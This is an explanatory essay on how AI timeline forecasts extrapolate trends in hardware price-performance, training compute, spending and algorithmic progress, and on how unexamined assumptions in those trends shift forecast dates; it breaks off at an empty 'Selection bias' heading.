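# How Trend Extrapolations Spread Through AI Safety Forecasts

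## How a trend-based AI forecast is built

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability distribution over years. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, use timelines to decide what to fund and how soon safeguards have to be ready. Many influential timelines are extrapolations. The forecaster takes a few quantities that researchers have tracked, such as the price of computer chips and the amount of computation used to train an AI model, assumes they will keep changing at roughly the same pace, and works out when they will reach levels that seem sufficient for that ability.

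A handful of organisations produce much of this work. Open Philanthropy, a funder whose staff wrote several of the early reports, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It says it began funding AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Epoch AI is a research institute that measures trends in AI and builds forecasting models from them. METR tests what AI models can do on their own and tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit led by the former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and maintains an interactive timelines model. Many readers of this work use LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), discussion sites where users vote posts up or down. Epoch AI posts its findings on the EA Forum to reach them.

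The forecasts influence funding decisions. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote that this view was important to the funder's plan to rank AI risk as highly as it did.

### What the forecasters are forecasting

"Transformative AI" is Karnofsky's term for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on consequences, so an AI that lacked many human abilities could still qualify if it excelled in a few important enough fields. Karnofsky also gave definitions that are easier to check, including AI that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The short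 definition is better known, but Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter it misunderstand it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more familiar term and the looser one. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), defines it as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term and forecasts narrower milestones instead. One is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for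 software engineering. Two forecasters can agree on every trend and still name different years because they are forecasting different milestones.

### Effective compute

Trend-based forecasts need a measurable, growing quantity that plausibly drives AI capability, and most use computation. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* breaks the best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, into two questions: how much computation would it take to train transformative AI, and when will somebody be able to afford it?

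Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

The amount of training compute a developer can buy depends on its budget and on price-performance, the amount of computation per dollar of hardware. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* calculates price-performance by multiplying the speed of a top chip by its working life in seconds and dividing by a price of $5,000, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2023. It puts the cost of that year's largest training run at $61 million. Multiplying the two figures gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits the size of the biggest runs at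 the time.

Developers also get better at using the computation they have. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Many people now call it "software progress", because better training data may account for a good part of it. If a new method reaches the old score with a third of the FLOP, each FLOP is worth three under the old method. Effective compute puts this gain on the same scale as hardware by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since a base year, so a figure for it means little unless that year is given. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a LessWrong post that put newer data into Davidson's model, uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. The model took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which comes to about 5 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP with 2022 as the base year and algorithms improving threefold a year.

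Davidson writes the whole thing as a product:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

When quantities multiply, so do their yearly growth factors. If spending triples, chip performance per dollar rises by half and algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9 times in the year. (In orders of magnitude, the three rates add.) The first two factors can be checked against current data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49×. Their product is 5.2, close to Epoch's separate figure of 5× a year for growth in frontier training compute. The match is partly luck, since the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, and developers have also been training for longer. Algorithmic progress can't be checked this way because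 nobody observes it directly.

### From growth rate to date

With a target and a growth rate, the date follows by division:

years to target = log(required effective compute ÷ current effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

In an invented case, the AI of interest needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3× a year, it gains 0.477 orders of magnitude annually, and the gap closes in about 25 years (12 ÷ 0.477). If it grows 10× a year, it gains one order of magnitude annually, and the gap closes in 12 years. The table varies both the gap and the growth rate.

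| Yearly growth | Gap of 10¹¹ | Gap of 10¹² | Gap of 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 27.6 years | 30.2 years | 32.7 years |
| 3× | 23.1 years | 25.2 years | 27.2 years |
| 4× | 18.3 years | 19.9 years | 21.6 years |
| 10× | 11 years | 12 years | 13 years |

Suppose a forecast assumes growth of 3× a year across a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude. If the target is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date is off by about two years. If the true growth rate is 4×, the date is off by more than five. Even a true rate of 3.3× would move the date as much as a target ten times lower. The growth rate matters more because it compounds every year until the gap closes, while the target enters the calculation only once. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's report, makes the same point about a real gap of about this size, where the dispute over which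 target to use matters very little compared with the growth rate.

This holds only for long gaps and moderate errors. A tenfold error is one twelfth of a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, but a quarter of a gap of four. Davidson's best guess is that four orders of magnitude separate AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that can do all of them, with anything from one to eight plausible. At Davidson's average speed of half an order of magnitude a year, the best guess gives eight years and the plausible range gives two to sixteen, so errors in the target are as much of a concern here as errors in the rate.

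The LessWrong update of Davidson's model changed two inputs separately, so their effects on the forecast can be compared. The original model had full automation of the economy arriving around 2040. Raising the growth of effective compute from about 2.5× to about 12× a year moved that date to late 2034. Cutting the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, with growth unchanged, moved it to 2032. Making both changes moved it to late 2028. Changing the requirement had the larger effect in this case, but the cut was five-thousandfold, and each tenfold reduction moved the date by an average of a little over two years.

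### What working models add

Growth in spending has to slow at some point, or a single training run would eventually cost more than the world produces in a year. Serious forecasts therefore allow for a slowdown. Epoch's model caps the cost of a run at a share of world output, somewhere between about 0.01% and 1.5%, and also caps algorithmic gains. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has computing power growing 2.6× a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

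Feedback has the opposite effect. If AI does part of the research that improves AI, growth speeds up as the target comes nearer. In Davidson's results, dividing four orders of magnitude by half an order a year gives eight years. Modelling human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully lengthens that to about twelve. Letting partly capable AI speed up research and attract money shortens it to about five.

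Epoch's model produces a range of dates by running many simulations, each with its own draw of growth rates, caps and compute requirement. The probability for a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement. The default settings gave a median of 2029, with one run in ten later than 2084. Epoch described the output as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as its authors' all-things-considered view.

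Even a well-measured trend supports less confidence the further it is extrapolated. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), by Farmer and Lafond, treats falling technology costs as a random walk with drift, in which each year's cost (on a log scale) equals last year's plus an average slope and a random shock. Each shock shifts all later costs, so forecast errors grow with the length of the forecast even if the slope is known exactly. A forecaster who instead assumes a straight line with independent noise around it leaves out this accumulation and will make the error band for 25 years out much too narrow. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a simpler rule of thumb, that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. By that rule, the 5× growth in training compute that Epoch measures from 2020 would last about six more years. Both versions of the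 invented example require at least twice that.

### When an assumption counts as unexamined

Extrapolation is still often the sensible place to start. In 2016, Karnofsky thought it generally useful to look for trends in measurable data, but for AI he found little beyond estimates of when computers would match the processing power of a brain. Researchers have far more data now. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. A forecaster who rejects the trend also needs another basis for the forecast.

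Any trouble lies in the background assumptions, which are the numbers and trends that a forecaster takes as given without trying to establish them. No forecaster can re-derive them all. In the sections that follow, a background assumption counts as unexamined if it meets any one of three conditions. "Unexamined" describes how the number got into the forecast, and does not mean that the number is wrong or that the forecaster hid anything.

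The forecaster adopts a figure from earlier work without checking whether the evidence still supports it. METR's simpler model has eight parameters, and its write-up openly describes their values as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". So if METR's model and an older one agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

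A forecast may apply a trend outside the range in which it was measured, such as to a different field, period or scale. Epoch's interactive model takes its rate of algorithmic progress, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, from computer vision and applies it to the training of transformative AI. Epoch recognized the problem and added a multiplier for the change of field, with values from a poll of its own staff. The multiplier makes the assumption explicit, but staff estimates can't replace measurements of progress in the new field.

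*Loss of the stated uncertainty.* The source gives a range, but the forecast keeps only the central estimate. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed that software progress was around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Combined with hardware growth of 5× a year, the central estimate closes the invented gap of twelve orders of magnitude in about seven years, the low end in twelve and the high end in five. A forecaster who copies only the 10× figure gets seven years without the range of five to twelve.

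## Hardware prices and the growth of training compute

The falling price of computation is the oldest trend in AI forecasting, and for a long time it was almost the only one. Computer speeds and prices were easy to plot, but nobody had yet tallied how much computation went into AI programs. A forecaster would estimate how many operations per second the human brain performs, then use Moore's law to find the year when machines would match that rate.

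### Forecasts from Moore's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Other people applied the term "Moore's law" to processor speed as well, and by the late 1990s a forecaster could cite the law for a doubling time of 12, 18 or 24 months. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) pointed out the ambiguity and proposed reading the law as a claim about computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, which is close to what forecasters now call price-performance.

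In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain from that needed to match the retina. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. As a check, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that power. The check works only if Kasparov's brain applied its computing power to chess with about one-thirtieth efficiency, and Moravec gave no support for this figure beyond calling it plausible.

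The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the computing power Moravec estimated for a human brain. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to use one to imitate a single human when millions of real humans were available. He instead forecast when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000. Personal computers then ran at a little over 100 million instructions a second, about a millionth of the target, and a millionfold gain takes 20 doublings. They would reach the target around 2017 if capacity doubled every 12 months, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, and around 2027 if it doubled every 18. Moravec wrote that the machines would appear in the 2020s. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he had thought that engineers could close a millionfold gap in only ten years.

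Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the low end of a range and worked out a high end from the brain's wiring:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. The low estimate was 67 times that speed, or six doublings. The high estimate, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ before rounding, was about 170,000 times that speed, or a little over 17 doublings. Bostrom projected that supercomputers would reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. The earlier year in each range is based on speed doubling every 12 months, and the later year on it doubling every 18 months.

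The hardware arrived on schedule. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by October 2005, as Bostrom recorded in a postscript, and Japan's Fugaku passed the high estimate in 2020. Human-level AI did not arrive with either machine. Bostrom had treated software as a separate problem and made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. In 2012, the image classifier AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning, but it owed little to new neuroscience.

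Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, a limit that covers his low estimate but not the dates for his high one. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he gave it less than even odds. Citing 2033 as his forecast therefore leaves out his uncertainty. Bostrom's and Moravec's figures of 10¹⁴ should be counted as one estimate, although Bostrom later reported that a separate calculation from the auditory system agreed with it.

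Ray Kurzweil brought the method to a mass audience. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, provides a rough test of both price forecasts. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI lists its price as $25,000, so $1,000 buys about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec's target is 2.5 times that figure and Kurzweil's is 250 times. If the figure grows 30% a year, it will reach Moravec's target in under four years and Kurzweil's in about 21. This comparison overstates progress in one respect, because low-precision operations do less than the instructions Moravec was counting, and understates it in another, because gaming chips are cheaper. Still, Moravec's date looks about right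 and Kurzweil's far too early.

Moravec misjudged how much AI developers would spend on hardware. They did not wait for a $1,000 machine, because one expensive training run produces a model that they can copy as often as they like. The economist Robin Hanson had raised nearly this point in an exchange on Moravec's paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), when he asked whether progress followed the computer of the median researcher or the biggest one that any researcher could use. If it was the median, he said, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. Today's leading labs have done something like giving supercomputers to a few researchers.

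### What a dollar of GPU buys

Most AI training now runs on GPUs (graphics processing units) and similar chips, which carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Researchers have measured these chips' price-performance several times and found quite different results.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, compared market prices with published specifications in *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). It found that, at recent rates, the price per FLOPS would take about 17 years to fall tenfold for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and only 5 years for 16-bit "fused multiply-add", which does a multiplication and an addition in one step. Performance rose fastest in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks need, because chipmakers had been adding circuits specialised for it.

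In *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu used a larger sample of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years overall, and about every 2.1 years for the models common in machine-learning research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a historical growth rate of about 30% a year for AI chips, below the 49% a year on Epoch's trends page for the period since 2023.

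| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 32-bit | 1.15× | 17 |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit | 1.26× | 10 |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit fused multiply-add | 1.58× | 5 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, all GPUs | 1.33× | 8.2 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, machine-learning GPUs | 1.40× | 6.9 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips historically | 1.30× | 8.8 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 1.49× | 5.8 |

Over twenty years, the slowest of these rates gives a 15-fold gain and the fastest a 10,000-fold gain, so the choice of rate matters a lot in a long forecast such as Cotra's. The fastest rate is also the least safe to extrapolate, because part of it comes from switching to arithmetic with fewer bits, and designers can't keep reducing the number of bits indefinitely.

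Chip makers can charge very different prices for similar peak speed. In Epoch AI's table of chip sales for early 2024, Nvidia's H100 costs $25,000, while AMD's MI300X costs $12,500 and has 1.3 times the peak speed. The AMD chip offered 2.6 times as much peak speed per dollar in the same quarter, a difference equal to more than three years of progress at 30% a year. Many buyers still paid Nvidia's price, in large part because of its software and networking, which peak speed doesn't measure. If a study samples only one maker's chips, or switches makers partway through, a difference of this size can appear in its results as a trend.

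These estimates can be checked against data on whole machines. Epoch AI found that the cost of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every 13 months (1.9× a year), while their performance has doubled every nine (2.5× a year). Performance per dollar has therefore risen about 1.33× a year, near the middle of the table. The true long-run figure is probably around 1.3× to 1.5× a year, compared with 2× for Moravec's doubling every 12 months.

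At the rates on Epoch's trends page, cheaper hardware accounts for only about a quarter of recent growth in training compute, counted in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from developers spending more, which nobody tracked systematically until 2018. Moravec's forecast relied on cheaper hardware alone.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

That year Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*. They chose about fifteen well-known results that had used a lot of computation for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. Where they could, they counted the operations in the network and multiplied by the amount of training. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by running time, rated speed and an assumed rate of utilisation. The series ran from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in late 2017. Over those five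 years the compute used in the largest runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

Amodei and Hernandez expected cost and physics to stop the trend eventually, and argued only that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon. But their sample was a poor guide to the long run. It was small, and it began with a model trained on two gaming GPUs, when researchers could still multiply their compute many times over just by using more chips. It also ended with one of the most compute-intensive projects of the decade.

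The trend reported in OpenAI's "AI and Compute" ended at about the time it was published. GPT-3, released in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which came out two and a half years earlier. With a 3.4-month doubling time, it would have used more than 500 times as much.

Researchers who went on to found Epoch AI assembled a much larger dataset. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and found that it had doubled about every six months since 2010. They said their result differed from OpenAI's because they covered a longer period and fitted the very largest models separately, and that either difference was enough to explain the gap. Later updates have barely changed the figure. Epoch's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives growth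 of 4.1× a year since 2010 for the most notable models, and its estimate for frontier training runs is 4–5× a year.

A doubling time of 3.4 months and one of six months sound like neighbouring estimates. Compounding separates them quickly:

3.4-month doubling: 72 months ÷ 3.4 = 21.2 doublings, and 2²¹·² ≈ 2.4 million

4.5× a year: 4.5⁶ ≈ 8,300

After six years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 300. In a model whose dates depend on effective compute, the higher rate would have put the 2024 level of hardware at about 2021. Later authors still repeated the 3.4-month figure.

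### The argument from cost

Critics of *AI and Compute* saw at once that the trend required rapidly growing spending. Training compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5× a year. If chip price-performance improves 1.3× a year, spending on the largest run has to grow almost ninefold annually. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise in four and a half years from $10 million to $200 billion, or about 1% of US output in 2018.

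Ryan Carey made this argument for AI Impacts in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). He used national efforts such as the Apollo programme to estimate the most that anyone would spend, and concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology extended the same trend in *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022). They found that, if it continued, a single training run would cost as much as annual US GDP before 2030. They also doubted that it could continue because of the supply of chips and the difficulty of making huge numbers of them work together. They wrote that the limit was at most a few years away and that the slowdown might already have begun.

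The predictions that the 3.4-month trend could not continue were right, but cost did not end it. Epoch's figure for the largest run of 2023 is $61 million, and Carey's ceiling was thousands of times higher. Developers had stopped far short of what they could have spent, perhaps because nobody had yet shown that larger models would earn the money back.

The argument was a much worse guide to whether growth in compute would continue at all. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI spent a reported $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and, Epoch AI notes, committed to about $50 billion for 2026. A reader of Lohn and Musser who expected computing power to fade as a source of progress after 2022 would have missed the largest build-out of computers in history. Extrapolating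 the 3.4-month doubling trend would have led to an even larger error, by overestimating growth.

The method still works if it starts from the slower trend. If a training run cost $61 million in 2023 and that cost grows 3.5× a year, it will pass $200 billion in about six and a half years, around 2030. The cost argument was therefore premature, but on present trends cost will begin to limit training runs within the period that most current forecasts cover.

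### Training runs, installed chips and spending

People quote at least three quantities as "the growth of AI compute": the compute used in the largest training run, the total capacity of the AI chips installed worldwide, and spending. *AI and Compute* measured the compute in the largest training runs, which is also what most effective-compute models need. Total chip capacity limits how many copies of a model can run and how many experiments researchers can try.

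| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4–5× | few data after early 2025 |
| Total installed AI chip capacity | 3.3× | since 2022 |
| New chip capacity sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 2023 to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | to late 2026 |

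All of these figures come from Epoch. A thousandfold increase takes between four and five years at the rate for training runs, almost six years at the rate for installed capacity and seven and a half at the rate for new sales. A forecaster who takes a figure from the wrong row can easily be off by two or three years from that mistake alone.

The growth rate of training compute is the best known of these rates and currently the hardest to verify. Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, because the companies have mostly stopped publishing enough to estimate their training compute. Indirect evidence is consistent with continued fast growth. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, and Epoch estimates from this that the company had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of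 2025. That is growth of roughly 4× a year, but it covers all of OpenAI's compute, which the company divides among training, experiments and serving customers.

Total installed capacity is growing 3.3× a year, faster than sales of new capacity, because it still reflects a surge in sales in 2023. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In 2023, when buyers rushed for the new H100, it grew roughly 6×. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the total will fall towards 2.5× as newer chips come to make up most of it, so anyone who extends the 3.3× is assuming that sales growth will speed up again. (The 2.6× in METR's simpler timelines model fits the sales data well.) There are some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says they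 aren't statistically significant and may just reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs probably used less than half. If the top two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Capital spending on AI may be $1 trillion in 2027, and it would have to more than double each year from there for the total to grow 4× a year, even allowing for better chips. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has started to speed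 up economic growth dramatically. It does not predict that growth will stop abruptly, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

Spending is the easiest of the three to observe because companies report it, but it is also the easiest to misread. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the AI capital spending of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year, but some of that goes to leases and power contracts for capacity that doesn't exist yet. Prices can also rise. According to Epoch AI, renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year because demand had outgrown supply. *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (TMTPost, 2026) reported that $5 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter was for short-term deals, at much higher prices than multi-year contracts. When a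 company pays extra to get chips quickly, its spending grows faster than its computing power. For most of the past decade, computing power grew faster than spending because each dollar bought more every year.

Continued funding for compute depends mostly on sales. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached a yearly rate of about $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It also notes that companies of this size have almost never grown so fast, and that growth within 2026 may already be slowing. The piece does not directly address how much compute anyone has.

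Spending is growing as well. According to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic has reported plans to spend more than $895 billion, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of the total due before the end of 2030. In the third quarter it lost $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion. The cloud companies that own most of the chips also have less cash to spare than they did. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would have to draw on savings or borrow to cover the difference.

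As of 2025, OpenAI projected that its compute would grow at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses those projections in a model where the length of task an AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute. In this model, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month arrives in 2029 if the past trend continues and in 2033 under OpenAI's projections. The model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on more compute for experiments. The delay would be shorter if AI systems could do the research themselves and find better algorithms without that additional compute.

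## Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from how much less computation newer models needed to match the performance of older ones.

The simpler way to estimate algorithmic progress is to track the least training compute used to reach a fixed score. A researcher picks a score on some test, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps each one that used less training compute than all those before it. If the first model to reach the score used 10²⁴ FLOP and the lowest figure two years later is 10²³, the requirement has fallen tenfold, or about 3.2× a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It needs few assumptions, but each line often has only a handful of models.

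The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once, including models with different scores. A simple version is:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). Because the formula divides by k, an analyst who underestimates k will overestimate what algorithms contribute. Analysts can easily get k wrong because newer models have usually had both more compute and better algorithms.

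### From image classifiers to language models

Danny Hernandez, a co-author of *AI and Compute*, and Tom Brown published the first widely used estimate in 2020. According to Epoch AI, they re-implemented 15 open-source image classifiers and compared the compute each needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. By 2019 the requirement was 44 times lower. That is about five and a half halvings in seven years, or one roughly every 16 months, which comes to 1.7× a year. (Cotra's Biological Anchors report started from the 16-month figure and slowed it down.)

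Epoch objected that the result depends heavily on the target score. An old model can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If the target is so hard that the old model couldn't reach it with any realistic amount of compute, algorithms seem to account for almost all the progress. The choice of target alone can change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten.

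In a 2022 Epoch study, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to about a hundred vision systems. They found that the compute requirement halved every nine months, a 2.5× improvement per year. The 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, or 8× to 1.4× per year, easily includes the earlier result. Epoch's interactive model uses the same rate of improvement, 0.4 orders of magnitude per year, taken from computer vision.

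In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the statistical approach to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and judged each by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That is 2.7× a year, with a range from 1.8× to 6.3×. Later authors usually round the estimate to 3×. Ho has since recalculated the interval with newer data and found a range from 1.5× to 64×.

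The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems before answering. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from post-training.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

AI benchmarks quickly stop being useful for comparing the best models, which score close to 100% within a year or two. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The paper assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, then estimates both capability and difficulty from the scores. This produces a longer series of capability scores than any single benchmark could.

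To find k, they looked inside three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share the same algorithms and data and differ in size, so a gap in capability between them should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models:

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate puts the fall in compute needed for a given capability at about 6× a year. But the three families contain only twelve models, and the estimates vary between them. Llama 2 alone implies 4× a year and Llama 3.1 implies 20×, and the full range runs from 1× to 50×. Estimating k from every model with known compute instead gave around 3×, while an ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20×. Because all of these figures come from the same capability scores, much of the disagreement is about method, and more benchmark results alone would not settle it.

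Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured a different quantity, the cost of running models. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 5× to 10× a year. To separate better algorithms from price competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a decline of about 3× a year. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the 90% interval was 1.5× to 6.8×.

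*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this 3× as agreeing with the 3× for training, and pools the two. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the match is a coincidence. Developers often make a small, cheap model by distillation, which means training it on the output of a large one. As the large models improve, so do the small ones, and the price of reaching a given score falls even if nobody has learned to train a large model more efficiently.

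Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the highest estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a dozen capability levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with the least training compute, using releases from 2023 to 2025. The slopes ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year. Their median was 16×, and a weighted average of their logarithms gave 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. The median is the safer of the two because one extreme slope can't move it far.

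Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, replied that a method whose results vary so widely isn't reliable. He first blamed two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew the point after Scher removed both and the median stayed at 16× while the average fell only to 44×. His other objections still apply. Newer models have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models do extra computation when answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. Even so, Shah agreed that 3× was too low for what Scher was measuring. When they each forecast the least compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later, Scher's central estimate implied a 20-fold fall and Shah's a 13-fold fall.

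Scher measured catch-up, the rate at which developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability level that someone has already reached. These developers know that the level is achievable and can train on the leader's output. Developers at the frontier have neither advantage, and a forecast of when AI will first reach a new level needs their rate of progress. Scher draws this distinction clearly, and because of it the estimate of 16–60× a year should not be used directly in an effective-compute model.

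| Study | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Epoch AI, vision | Training image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×, later 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, on 38 combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 3× | 1.5–6.8× |
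| Scher | Training, catch-up only, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |

### Selection bias

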